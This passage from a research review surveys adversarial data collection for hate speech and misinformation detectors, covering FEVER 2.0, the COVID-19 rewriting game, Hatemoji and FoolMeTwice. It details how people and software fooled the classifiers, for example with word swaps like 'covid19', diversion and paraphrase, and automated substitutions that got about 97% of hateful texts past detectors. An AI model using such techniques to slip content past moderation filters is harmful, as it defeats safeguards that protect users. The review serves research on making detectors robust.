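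Dinan and colleagues did make such a comparison. After only 1,000 messages of each kind, their detectors trained on adversarial and standard data did about equally well on standard messages, with F1 scores of 83.0 and 83.3. On the adversarial messages from round 1, the adversarially trained detector scored 71.8 and the other 51.7. Having people write against a target model therefore helped, though mainly on other messages written the same way.

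The detector did worse on the original Wikipedia comments because it raised more false alarms. After three rounds it caught 86.1% of the offensive comments, up from 81.5% before any retraining. But its precision, the share of flagged comments that really were offensive, fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The detector trained on standard data lost only three points of precision. Dinan and colleagues' writers supplied only offensive messages, so the adversarial data contained no examples of innocent messages that look similar to them. Vidgen and colleagues' first round was less imbalanced, with 65% hateful texts, but after training on it their detector also became less accurate on HateCheck's acceptable cases.

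Contrast pairs supply those innocent texts, so they could well explain much of the gain after round 2. A German project offers a partial test. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) ran four rounds, each with a different source of texts.

- In round 1, seven writers tried to fool the model however they liked.
- In round 2, they mainly checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English texts that the German model had got wrong.
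- In round 3, they checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hateful, nearly all of them false alarms.
- In round 4, nine writers altered difficult texts from the earlier rounds to reverse their labels.

The rounds produced 10,996 texts, and training on them raised the detector's macro F1 on the project's own test set from 62.3 to 82.2. To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues took 800 training texts from each, added them to the older training data, and measured accuracy on the German version of HateCheck. The starting accuracy was 76.8%.

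| 800 texts added from | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Free writing | +2.8 |
| Translations | +1.2 |
| Newspaper sentences | −2.1 |
| Altered texts | +1.3 |
| All four rounds, mixed | +9.8 |

The mixture did more than three times as well as any single source, and 800 mixed texts produced most of the 12.2-point gain from the full training set. The altered texts alone made the detector overcorrect, raising accuracy on negated hate by 55 points but lowering accuracy on direct threats by 38. This may be because the detector was rarely trained on both an altered text and its original, since most of the originals belonged to earlier rounds and were not in the sample.

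This suggests that no single component accounts for most of the improvement, and that a detector needs difficult examples of both labels. It doesn't show what the target model contributed, because every source depended on the model's errors or uncertainty in some way. Measuring that contribution would require a comparison group of equally trained writers who produced contrast pairs with no model to fool.

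### New kinds of text undo the progress

The writers in Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds used few emoji. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued from the fourth round with three more, in which every text had to contain at least one emoji. Ten trained writers produced 5,912 texts in three weeks. Half of these were altered versions of the other half, written to form contrast pairs. To alter a text, the writer could either change the emoji and keep the words, or keep the emoji and change the words as little as possible.

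The target model was a newer type trained on all the earlier data, but it misclassified more than 60% of the writers' original texts in the first emoji round, a higher rate than at the start of Vidgen and colleagues' project. It had learned to recognise hostility in words but often missed it when it was expressed with emoji. When emoji replaced both the group's name and the threat or insult, the model classified only 3% of cases correctly.

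One round of retraining, with about 2,000 texts, fixed most of this. The model error rate fell by 24 points, then by one point in the following round. F1 on the emoji test sets rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first retraining and stayed at about 0.76 after the next two, while F1 on the older, text-only tests slipped from 0.85 to 0.84. Accuracy on a separate suite of 3,930 emoji cases, also written by Kirk and colleagues, rose from 77.9% to 87.9% after the first retraining, then was 86.7% and 87.1% after the next two. The emoji test sets contain only 593 texts, so small differences between the later rounds mean little, but there is no sign that the last two rounds helped.

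Dinan and colleagues saw a similar reversal. Their writers' average score fell from 4.56 out of five in round 1 to 2.56 and then 1.6, but rose to 2.89 when the task changed to continuing a conversation. One writer replied "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who had just said they love to read. The reply is an insult only in context, and the detector received only the reply. After further training, a detector that also received the conversation reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for the same design without it. Retraining can fix a weakness only if the detector's input includes the information that determines the label.

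### Hate speech detection in 2025 and 2026

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found 62 English hate speech detectors on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which together had 98,861 downloads in a month. The detector trained on Vidgen and colleagues' data accounted for 65,880 of those downloads.

Shen and colleagues tested the detector and seven others on 7,838 texts that six language models had written about 34 groups. It came third with an F1 of 0.825, behind TweetHate, a detector trained on collections of tweets (0.864), and OpenAI's moderation tool (0.852). On posts people had written on social media, it scored 0.660, again behind TweetHate (0.742). Some of those posts came from Twitter, which may have helped TweetHate. Still, adversarial collection had produced a good general detector, but not an unusually good one.

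Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment with their own code. The detector scored 0.818 on the same machine-written texts but only 0.549 on the human posts. In a separate comparison by target group, it and almost all the other detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Becker and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds they set for calling a text hateful, because it did not happen in the original results. If they are right, a detector trained on thousands of contrast pairs can still react to a group's name, and the threshold determines whether that reaction shows up in the results.

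Hate speech detectors are still easy to evade deliberately. Shen and colleagues used software that replaces important words with similar ones until a detector's output changes. It got about 97% of 120 hateful texts past each of three leading detectors, including TweetHate and OpenAI's tool. Becker and colleagues found somewhat lower success rates on a fresh sample, but the same attacks worked best.

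Research has moved towards implied, contextual and multilingual hate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Becker and colleagues cite newer benchmarks where systems catch explicit hate but miss the same hostility when it is written as a reasoned argument. The source of the training texts is also changing. *PersonaHate* (2026), for example, uses personas to synthesise hate speech data at scale.

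### Pay and protection for the writers

One attraction of synthetic data is that people don't have to spend weeks writing abuse. Vidgen and colleagues paid their writers £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage of £10.85, and also paid them for training and meetings. Ten people worked for 12 weeks and ten for the last four. They had half a day of training, at least one individual session and a short group meeting every working day, and they could message the experts with questions at any time. The project leaders supervised the writers' visits to hateful sites and followed published guidance on monitoring well-being.

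Kirk and colleagues paid the same rate, and £20 an hour to the expert who checked quality. They provided briefings, regular check-ins and mental health support. Online abuse had personally targeted 55% of Vidgen and colleagues' writers and seven of the 11 people on Kirk and colleagues' annotation team. That experience may have helped them write convincing texts, but it also makes the work harder to justify without proper support. Neither team seems to have reported how the writers fared.

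These protections also affect the data. Both teams say they kept the number of writers small because they needed to train and support them. Hiring more would reduce the influence of each writer's habits on the data, but it would also expose more people to the material.

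## Rewriting a known falsehood until a detector accepts it

Validators can usually judge whether a text is hateful by reading it, but whether a claim is false depends on facts outside the text, so checking the label on every new text takes research. To avoid this, writers can start from a claim that fact-checkers have already found false and change only its wording. This is called a meaning-preserving rewrite. Because the claim is still false, a detector that rejects the original but accepts the rewrite has made an error.

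This method works only if the rewrite keeps the claim the same. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the opposite kind of edit in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, keeping an article's style but distorting its facts, swapping who did what to whom, or inventing a causal link. A writer who changes the facts by accident may turn a false claim into a true one. The detector would then be right to accept it, but the project would count this as the detector's error and train the next model on a wrong label.

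### The game

Čegiň, Šimko and Brusilovsky (2022), in *A Game for Crowdsourcing Adversarial Examples for False Information Detection*, had players reword false tweets about COVID-19 until a classifier rated them likely to be real. The tweets came from a dataset of 10,700 posts that Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fighting an Infodemic*. Čegiň and colleagues kept only tweets that the classifier had correctly labelled false. They dropped any under 90 characters, then any that were ambiguous or mostly names and places, which left 41 tweets.

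The target model was a support vector machine, a simple classifier. Its only input was how often each word appeared, with more weight on rarer words. Its F1 score on the dataset's own test set was 93.32 out of 100.

After each edit, the player saw the probabilities the model gave to "real" and "false", and how much the edit had changed them. A hint highlighted the word whose removal would change the prediction most. Each hint deducted one point from a maximum of ten in the basic challenge. A leaderboard showed the top five players. Three of the four kinds of challenge required a "real" probability of at least 70%, while the other set a random target between 50% and 70%. One kind also limited the number of tries, and another banned hints but offered up to twice the points.

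A rewrite could not exceed 280 characters, and its Levenshtein distance from the original could be at most 70% of the original's length. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The distance limit stopped players from replacing the whole tweet, but not from changing its claim. Adding "not" and a space can reverse a claim with four insertions, and a 100-character tweet allowed 70 edits.

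The 17 players were Slovaks with a background in IT and some knowledge of false-information detection. They produced 130 rewrites in about 17 hours of play. The researchers removed two that had changed the information and three that players had skipped immediately. Of the remaining 125, 80 (64%) reached the target score. An attempt took 8 minutes 16 seconds on average, so there was one success for about every 13 minutes of play. Adversarial NLI took three to six minutes per verified example, but its writers composed new statements and did not have to preserve the information in an existing one.

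The 64% was measured differently from the verified fooling rate for Adversarial NLI. Čegiň and colleagues counted each challenge once, however many edits the player submitted, and checked the rewrites themselves instead of using separate validators. Both choices could raise the figure. The scoring could also lower it, because a rewrite that the model rated 60% real usually counted as a failed attempt, even though the model's label had changed.

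### What the players' edits exposed

Players made 1,905 single-word edits, of which 1,530 were substitutions. About two thirds of all the edits raised the "real" score. Čegiň and colleagues sorted the more deliberate changes into seven types. Using a different name for a person, place or thing was the most common, followed by abbreviating or expanding words and rewording phrases. The others altered spelling, tense, units, or singular and plural forms. The best players used every type and tended to change the words around a highlighted hint. Weaker players mostly changed the hint itself, ran out of ideas and gave up.

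Changing "coronavirus" or "covid-19" to "covid19" in a tweet usually raised its "real" score sharply, and players learned to make that change early. In this context all three terms name the same disease, so the substitution can't make a false claim true. The spelling is therefore a superficial cue, and players found it without analyzing the training data.

The cue comes from how the dataset was built. Patwa and colleagues took the real posts from 14 official and news sources on Twitter, including the World Health Organization, and the false ones from fact-checking websites and social media. The official accounts often used the hashtag #COVID19. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Bang, Ishii and colleagues, 2021) lists it as the second most frequent term in the real posts and the tenth in the false ones, where "covid" and "coronavirus" are the most frequent.

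Some of the false posts read like a fact-checker's description of a rumour rather than the rumour itself. Two of the game's examples begin "Facebook post that compares deaths in Italy" and "claimed that a vaccine for coronavirus has been discovered", and "says" and "video" are among the ten most frequent words in the false posts. A classifier trained on such texts may partly be learning to recognise fact-checkers' summaries. The correct label is also unclear, because a sentence reporting that someone made a false claim can be true.

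Larger models could use the same kinds of differences. Bang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the dataset, and it reached an F1 of 98.13 on the test set. With only 64 randomly chosen training posts, the model still scored 89.09, which suggests that the two classes are very easy to tell apart. On a second, small set of COVID-19 tweets, the fully trained model scored 33.65 and labelled about four in five of the real tweets false. The most frequent word in those real tweets was "#coronavirus". Different labelling rules may explain some of the drop, but a detector that had learned to associate that word with falsehood would make the same errors.

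### One expert against two neural networks

Čegiň and colleagues then tested whether the same kinds of edit would work on models that do more than count words. One of the game's best players, who had read their analysis, succeeded in 18 of 25 challenges against DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and then in 23 of 29 against an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in order.

DistilBERT was harder to fool at first. It gave the original tweets an average "real" score of 0.096%, compared with 6.35% for the word-frequency classifier, and most edits changed that score by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The expert failed the first seven challenges, then learned to follow these tiny changes and won the next 18 in a row. The last edit often raised the score by more than 70 percentage points.

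The live display therefore seems to have mattered a lot. Someone posting on a platform that shows only whether a post stayed up would not see the small changes in the display that guided the expert, so the game is better for finding the detector's weaknesses than for estimating how often real authors would find them.

The results also can't show which network was easier to fool. The expert needed an average of 16 tries per success against DistilBERT and seven against the LSTM, but faced the LSTM last, after plenty of practice on the same pool of tweets. Čegiň and colleagues also don't report how many of the 80 original rewrites would have fooled either network without further changes. Developers would want to know that, because rewrites that fool several models are more likely to expose a problem in the data than a quirk of one classifier.

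### When a cure becomes a treatment

The paper gives the change from "Cure for Corona Virus" to "Treatment for #covid19!" as one example of a rewrite that preserved the information. A cure ends a disease, while a treatment may only ease the symptoms or improve the patient's chances. Doctors can treat many diseases they cannot cure, including COVID-19. Taken on its own, the second phrase makes a weaker claim that could be true when the first is false, so the rewrite did not preserve the original claim.

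The original label may still be correct after the rewrite. The game excluded tweets under 90 characters, so the phrase must come from a longer one. If the rest of the tweet recommended garlic, both versions would be false, but if it announced that doctors had found something that helped, the first version might be false and the second true.

*Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser test from fact-checking practice, which matches two messages if a single fact-check could answer both, even if their meanings differ. A fact-check showing that garlic has no effect on the virus would answer both the "cure" and the "treatment" tweet, but one reporting only that no cure exists would not. This test is arguably better for deciding whether a label can carry over, but it isn't easy to apply. Kazemi and colleagues found that asking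 annotators to imagine a hypothetical fact-check didn't help. Instead, they had annotators rate how similar the claims were, with written guidance that reserved the top rating for pairs that one fact-check could cover.

The "cure" example passed the researchers' own check, which rejected only two rewrites, a low number they credit to disciplined players. Studies with separate checkers have found many more faulty rewrites. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Workers could only replace single words, and they saw the model's response after each change. They succeeded 86% of the time when they did not have to preserve the meaning, but on only 48.8% of 170 reviews when they did. Other people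 judged that 58% of those successes had kept the original sentiment, so workers fooled the model without changing the sentiment on roughly 28% of the reviews.

Of the rewrites that failed to fool the model, 90% kept their original sentiment. The successful ones were much more likely to have changed it, which makes sense, since turning a negative review into a positive one is an easy way to get a "positive" label. Similarly, a writer can get a "real" label for a false claim by softening it until it is true. Sentiment is also easier to preserve than factual content. One worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", and raters still found the review negative, although it no longer made the same complaint.

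Independent checking would not settle every case. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two annotators compared pairs of rewrites and chose the one that better preserved the meaning. When both had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### The missing retraining step

Čegiň and colleagues did not retrain any model on the rewrites, though they suggest doing so to keep the best players interested, because those players had started to find the challenges too easy. The evidence therefore covers only the first half of a round, collecting the rewrites, on one dataset and with small models that were already old in 2022. It shows that people can find the cues a model relies on, but not whether training on the rewrites would end that reliance or only shift it to other cues.

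Retraining on these rewrites alone could also do harm. They are all labelled false, so a detector might start treating "covid19" as a sign of falsehood and flag health agencies, much as Dinan and colleagues' one-sided data led to more false alarms. A better training set would also include true tweets reworded in the same ways, and contrast pairs made with edits like Zhou and colleagues', which change the facts but keep the style.

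Šimko writes in *Supervisor's review of the dissertation* (2025) that Čegiň also investigated how the game's examples strengthen models after retraining, but the review gives no results, and no published study of this seems to exist. None of the four research questions in Čegiň's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning With Human in the Loop for Textual Augmentation* (2025), concerns retraining a misinformation detector. According to *Ján Čegiň has successfully defended his thesis on LLM-based data augmentation*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, he changed direction after ChatGPT appeared. The three researchers' next paper together, *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023), tested whether a language model could replace crowdworkers on a task unrelated to misinformation.

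No other team appears to have published the missing step for misinformation either. The closest match to the game's method is *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers trained a classifier to detect when a sentence added to a story described a character being injured. Contractors then rewrote passages describing injuries until the classifier's score fell below 5%. They used a tool that highlighted influential words and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the score.

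After retraining, contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Retraining did not make the classifier worse on ordinary story passages, where it missed two of 2,447 injurious examples both before and after. The added robustness can't be attributed to human rewriting alone, because about two thirds of the added training examples were GPT-3 paraphrases of passages people had written.

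The contractors' labels also needed checking. Contractors could submit a passage only if they believed it described an injury, but labellers marked just 46% of the 1,492 training passages from the first, unaided round as injurious. Ziegler and colleagues could catch those mistakes by having people read the passages. A misinformation project would have to compare every rewrite with its original and check the facts again whenever the claim had changed.

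## Writing new claims to defeat fact-checking systems

Writers have much less fact-checking to do when they base new claims on a reference document, because the document shows whether each claim is true. This method suits evidence-based detectors because a writer can target the detector's search for evidence, its comparison of the claim with that evidence, or both.

Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, wrote claims of all three kinds against detectors that search Wikipedia. One claim was "No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents". Harvard's page refutes it by listing eight, but the claim does not name Harvard, so a search for its words is unlikely to reach that page. Another was that the September Dossier, a British government document, had revealed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The right page is easy to find,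 but it repeats the allegation in one sentence and states in the next that all the dossier's allegations proved false. A detector that uses only the closest-matching sentence will therefore get the label wrong.

A third claim, that the Spanish town of Nerva is larger than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, makes both steps difficult. The detector has to find the area of the province that contains Nerva, although the claim doesn't mention that province, and then infer that a town can't be larger than its province.

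### FEVER 2.0

Kim and Allan wrote these claims for FEVER 2.0, a competition that the team behind FEVER ran in 2019. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe it in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. It had three phases:

- **Build.** Teams trained evidence-based detectors on FEVER. The organisers hosted eight systems: the four best from the previous year's competition, a simple baseline and three new entries.
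- **Break.** Other teams each submitted up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. They could try out claims on the hosted systems and have samples of 50 scored twice a day. The organisers then checked the claims for grammar, correct labels and compliance with the guidelines.
- **Fix.** Anyone could use half of the breakers' claims to improve a system. The organisers kept the other half as a hidden test.

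The organisers scored systems by the share of claims for which they gave the right label and, unless that label was "not enough information", also cited the right evidence. This is called the FEVER score. Two further measures build on it, both from an earlier paper by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*:

$$\mathrm{Potency}(a)=c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(1-f_{s,a}\right)$$

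$$\mathrm{Resilience}(s)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}c_a\,f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a\in A}c_a}$$

Here f is the FEVER score of system s on the claims of breaker a, S is the set of systems, A is the set of breakers, and c is the share of a breaker's claims that passed the organisers' check. Potency is the systems' average failure rate on a breaker's claims, multiplied by c. Resilience is a system's average score across the breakers, with more weight on breakers with a higher c.

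For the winning breaker, the average failure rate was 78.80%, and 84.81% of the claims passed the check, so its potency was 0.8481 × 0.7880 = 66.83%.

The scaling can make a large difference. In their earlier paper, Thorne and colleagues tested an automatic paraphrasing attack that made systems fail 65.64% of the time. Only 34% of a sample of its claims were sound, and multiplying by that share cut the attack's potency to 22.32%, below the 43.46% for unaltered FEVER claims.

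Unaltered claims score that high because the systems often failed on them too. The eight systems in FEVER 2.0 had an average FEVER score of about 58% on the ordinary test, so they failed on about 42% of its claims. They failed nearly twice as often on the winning breaker's claims.

Potency differs from the verified fooling rate in two ways. It counts a correct label with the wrong evidence as a failure, and it multiplies the share of claims that are sound by the system's failure rate, whether or not the failures were on sound claims. Suppose a breaker submits 100 claims, 65 are sound and a system fails on 80. The potency is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. If all 35 unsound claims are among the 80 failures, the system failed on only 45 sound ones. A system that judges a mislabelled claim correctly is marked wrong, so potency probably overstates the success of careless breakers.

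All eight systems did much worse on the breakers' claims than on ordinary ones.

| System | FEVER score, ordinary test | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Scores on the ordinary test did not predict resilience well. Papelo and GPLSI scored less than a point apart on that test, but Papelo was the most resilient system and only the baseline was less resilient than GPLSI. UNC is the NSMN system that did badly on Schuster and colleagues' balanced test.

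### Who the breakers were

The breakers were research teams, although some accounts describe them as crowdworkers, and several used automatic methods. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) compares the entries. The organisers supplied a baseline that used rules to alter existing claims.

| Entry | Claims in the hidden test | Average failure rate | Sound claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
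| TMLab (Samsung, Poland) | 79 | 78.80% | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP (Columbia University) | 501 | 68.51% | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg (University of Massachusetts Amherst) | 102 | 79.66% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 60.34% | 82.33% | 49.68% |

In *TMLab*, Samsung researchers Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019) adapted the language model GPT-2 to write sentences that mixed facts from two linked Wikipedia pages. One output places the Polish city of Bydgoszcz in Portugal. Two linguists independently labelled each generated claim and agreed on only 58.5% of them. Most of the claims were false and 4.3% were supported, so the team added 51 handwritten claims to the 104 generated ones.

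Thorne and colleagues call Kim and Allan's entry, from Massachusetts, mostly manual. Kim and Allan wrote six of their seven types of claim by hand, but they used a template for the seventh, comparisons of area, which made up 100 of their 203 claims. Systems failed on their claims slightly more often than on the winner's, but Kim and Allan lost because more than a third of their claims were unsound.

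Part of the trouble was a disagreement about what the labels mean. When Wikipedia described something as "not clear", Kim and Allan labelled the claim "not enough information". One example was the claim that in 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved the theorem named after him, since Wikipedia says it is not clear whether he had a proof. The checkers rejected 17 of the 20 claims of this type in the hidden test. Kim and Allan could not tell whether the checkers had treated the "not clear" sentence as evidence or found evidence elsewhere.

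The result therefore doesn't show that a language model writes harder claims than people do. The systems' average FEVER score was 38% on the 44 generated claims that passed the check. Every system scored zero on nine paraphrases, a type that Niewiński and colleagues list among their handwritten claims. The samples are small, but the handwritten claims seem to have contributed a good deal to the win.

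### The one repaired system

Only the Columbia team entered the fix phase. Its system's resilience rose by 3.69 points, from 32.92% to 36.61%, and its ordinary FEVER score rose by 1.72 points to 68.80%. (Kim and Allan give 68.80% as its score on the breakers' claims, which would have been a spectacular repair, but the figure comes from the ordinary test.)

Hidey and colleagues trained both versions of their system on the original FEVER data, without the breakers' claims, and changed the design. They added a component that ranks Wikipedia pages, trained the system to choose evidence and predict the label together, and wrote rules for date arithmetic to handle claims in which a breaker has replaced, for example, "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005". So FEVER 2.0 tested whether engineers could repair known weaknesses, but not whether training on adversarial data would repair them.

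The team had also written one of the four sets of claims used to measure resilience, and it designed the repair to address the weaknesses those claims exposed. The results were uneven even on the team's own development claims.

| Kind of claim | Evidence found, before | Evidence found, after | Label right, before | Label right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined together | 92.0% | 92.0% | 17.0% | 40.7% |
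| Reworded dates | 79.6% | 79.6% | 31.0% | 53.5% |
| Facts from several linked pages | 29.1% | 45.4% | 55.8% | 33.7% |
| Order of events across linked pages | 10.3% | 13.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

On claims that joined facts or reworded dates, the original system usually found the evidence but misjudged it, and the repaired system did considerably better. On claims that drew on several pages, the repaired system found the evidence more often but labeled fewer claims correctly. Hidey and colleagues suspect that it had learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of how claims relate to evidence. Both versions failed on questions about the order of events, such as whether the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state.

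The competition ended there, so nobody attacked the repaired system. Hidey and colleagues concede that a system built from separate components may need repairing again whenever attackers change technique.

### FoolMeTwice

In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) had writers try to fool other people instead of a model. They built a game in which Google employees wrote 12,968 claims, about half of them true, from 2,254 Wikipedia pages.

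The game gave each writer a page and asked them to write a true or false claim and mark one or two passages that proved or disproved it. As the writer typed, a simple search system showed the passages it would retrieve for the claim and highlighted the matching words. Writers were told to word the claim so that the decisive passage did not rank first, so they were trying to defeat the search system rather than a classifier.

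Another player, the voter, then saw two claims and had to pick the false one. The voter started with 120 points and lost one each second and 30 for each passage of evidence they requested. If the voter chose correctly, they kept their remaining points and the writers got the rest of the 120. Neither side scored if the voter chose wrong.

A voter who asks for two passages and chooses correctly after 20 seconds keeps 120 − 60 − 20 = 40 points, and the writers get the other 80. If the voter spots a silly claim at once, the writers get almost nothing. If a claim is impossible to settle, voters can only guess, and about half the guesses will be wrong. Such a claim would earn the writers at most about 60 points on average, even if every voter used up nearly all the points before guessing. A hard claim that voters can settle with evidence earns more. Players could also flag faulty claims, and the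 researchers used voters' errors to look for bad labels.

FoolMeTwice's claims contained fewer superficial cues than FEVER's. When Eisenschlos and colleagues trained BERT to tell true claims from false ones using the claims alone, it scored 61.9% on FoolMeTwice and 79.1% on FEVER. With the evidence included, it scored 78.1% and 93.3%. (The claim-only FEVER score is higher than the 61.7% Schuster and colleagues reported for three labels because Eisenschlos and colleagues dropped the "not enough information" claims.)

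Some of the gap between 61.9% and 79.1% may come from the amount of training data, since FEVER has roughly ten times as many claims from which to learn cues. Eisenschlos and colleagues found more direct support by listing the two-word phrases that best predicted falsehood in each dataset's training claims and in its development claims. Seven phrases, including "did not" and similar ones, were on both lists for FEVER, while the two lists for FoolMeTwice had none in common. Some cues remained in FoolMeTwice, since 61.9% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

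Eisenschlos and colleagues also examined 50 claims that both a model and the voters had got wrong, and sorted them by the writer's strategy.

| Strategy | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 26% | Asking whether a character was in a series' pilot, when the evidence gives the title of the episode that introduced her |
| Reasoning | 26% | Calling a composer's son his second cousin, because the composer had married a cousin |
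| Paraphrase | 22% | Writing that a judge "shuffled off this mortal coil" instead of that he died |
| Diversion | 16% | Using a baseball player's nickname, so that a search finds the story of the nickname and not his later career |
| Controversy | 8% | Asserting one reading of a film's ending when the page also gives the opposite reading |

Diversion makes the evidence harder to find, reasoning makes the claim harder to compare with the evidence, and paraphrase can do either. Some of the difficulty came from flaws in the data, since two of the 50 claims had the wrong label and two lacked necessary evidence. The "true" label on the second-cousin claim is also doubtful, because a cousin's child is strictly a first cousin once removed. Another claim, that animal hunts in the Colosseum went on until the 10th century, is labeled false on the evidence that they continued "until at least 523", which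 doesn't rule out a later end.

### Is fooling people a good substitute?

Claims written to fool human opponents have to be plausible, as false claims that spread usually are, and they don't depend on the quirks of one classifier. In FoolMeTwice, they also contained fewer giveaway phrases, even though no classifier was used to detect them.

The search results show the effect of letting writers see the output of the system they are trying to defeat. The table gives the share of the evidence that each search method placed in its top ten passages. The first method matches words, and the writers saw results from a method of the same type. They did not see results from the second, which is a neural method.

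| Search method | FEVER | FoolMeTwice |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 53.2% | 28.3% |
| Neural search (DPR) | 58.7% | 51.0% |

Word matching lost 25 points and neural search lost about eight. The writers had learned to defeat the kind of system they were writing against, and only part of the difficulty carried over to the other kind.

People and detectors seem to find some of the same claims hard. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 200 FoolMeTwice claims to crowdworkers and to the model then behind ChatGPT. Workers who read retrieved passages but not the model's answers correctly judged 79% of the claims the model got right and 54% of those it got wrong. For workers who saw only the claims, the figures were 61% and 49%. However, the model and the workers with passages used the same search results, which contained all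 the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, so part of the overlap may be due to failed searches that misled both.

A game between people would not reveal other classifier weaknesses. Changing "covid-19" to "covid19" fooled the classifier in Čegiň and colleagues' game, but it would not fool a human voter. Conversely, an obscure fact can fool a voter who hasn't heard of it but not a model trained on the page it comes from.

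FoolMeTwice's larger drawback is that its human opponents don't change when developers retrain a detector, so it works better as a source of varied, difficult claims than as a way to find a particular detector's failures.

### Scores in 2026

FEVER 2.0 is still difficult for small current models. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 93 FEVER 2.0 claims and 100 ordinary FEVER claims. The model searched either a tiny collection of annotated evidence or all of Wikipedia.

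| Collection searched | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated evidence only | 81.0% | 74.2% |
| All of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| All of Wikipedia, repeat run | 66.0% | 51.6% |

These figures count correct labels whatever evidence was cited, so they are not comparable with the 2019 resilience scores. A closer comparison is Columbia's repaired system, which labelled 48.13% of the full FEVER 2.0 development set correctly. The improvement over that system looks small, but accuracy varied by label. Searching all of Wikipedia, the Qwen model was right on 45 of the 62 claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, about the same as with the tiny collection. On the 31 claims labelled "not enough information", its correct answers fell from 25 to eight. Across both datasets, nearly all the errors of this kind were definite verdicts on claims labelled "not enough information". Some of those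 labels could be wrong, if Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators missed.

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten open-weights models the same preselected passages. Accuracy ranged from 60.2% to 79.6% on the FEVER 2.0 claims and from 72.0% to 85.0% on the ordinary ones. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better on FEVER 2.0 than the 9-billion-parameter one. Some of the remaining errors come from odd wording. For instance, two claims used "started living" to mean "was born", and the smaller model treated the phrase as ambiguous.

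Pavlíček and colleagues used all these claims while developing their system, so the scores may not hold for new ones. Frontier models may well do better, since Claude Fable 5 judged scientific claims accurately when it was given the evidence.

The claim-only cues in the original FEVER data still influence models trained on it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) found that small classifiers able to read the claim reached about 84% accuracy. When the evidence changed but the claim did not, these classifiers tended to keep the answer that was correct for the original pair.

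Recent scores on FoolMeTwice are harder to find. In Si and colleagues' 2023 test, the ChatGPT model judged 59.5% of the claims correctly from memory and 78.0% with retrieved passages. People scored 59% without the passages and 73% with them. Current models would probably score higher, but they have very likely trained on the Wikipedia pages behind the claims.

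## Does training on adversarially written examples help with ordinary content?

A detector that gets better at claims written to fool it may not get better at ordinary content, meaning the texts it meets in use, in their natural proportions. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. Writers who try to fool a detector find real weaknesses in it.
2. Retraining on their texts removes those weaknesses.
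3. Removing them makes the detector more accurate on ordinary content.

The most careful experiments on this question used question answering and natural language inference tasks. There is less evidence on detectors, and it comes mainly from studies of hate speech and offensive messages.

### Do writers find real weaknesses?

People trying to fool a classifier often find its weaknesses without being told what they are. Players of the COVID-19 game found the "covid19" spelling on their own, and Dinan and colleagues' writers found the detector's reliance on swear words. But texts that fool a model also include mislabelled and disputed ones, which can outnumber the rest.

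*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies this in a mathematical model of the method. It assumes that developers always produce a classifier whose error rate on its training data is within a small amount, ε, of the best possible, and that writers then find all the texts the classifier gets wrong, in their natural proportions. Both assumptions are generous to the method. The paper also assumes that a share δ of the texts have random labels, perhaps because people disagree about them.

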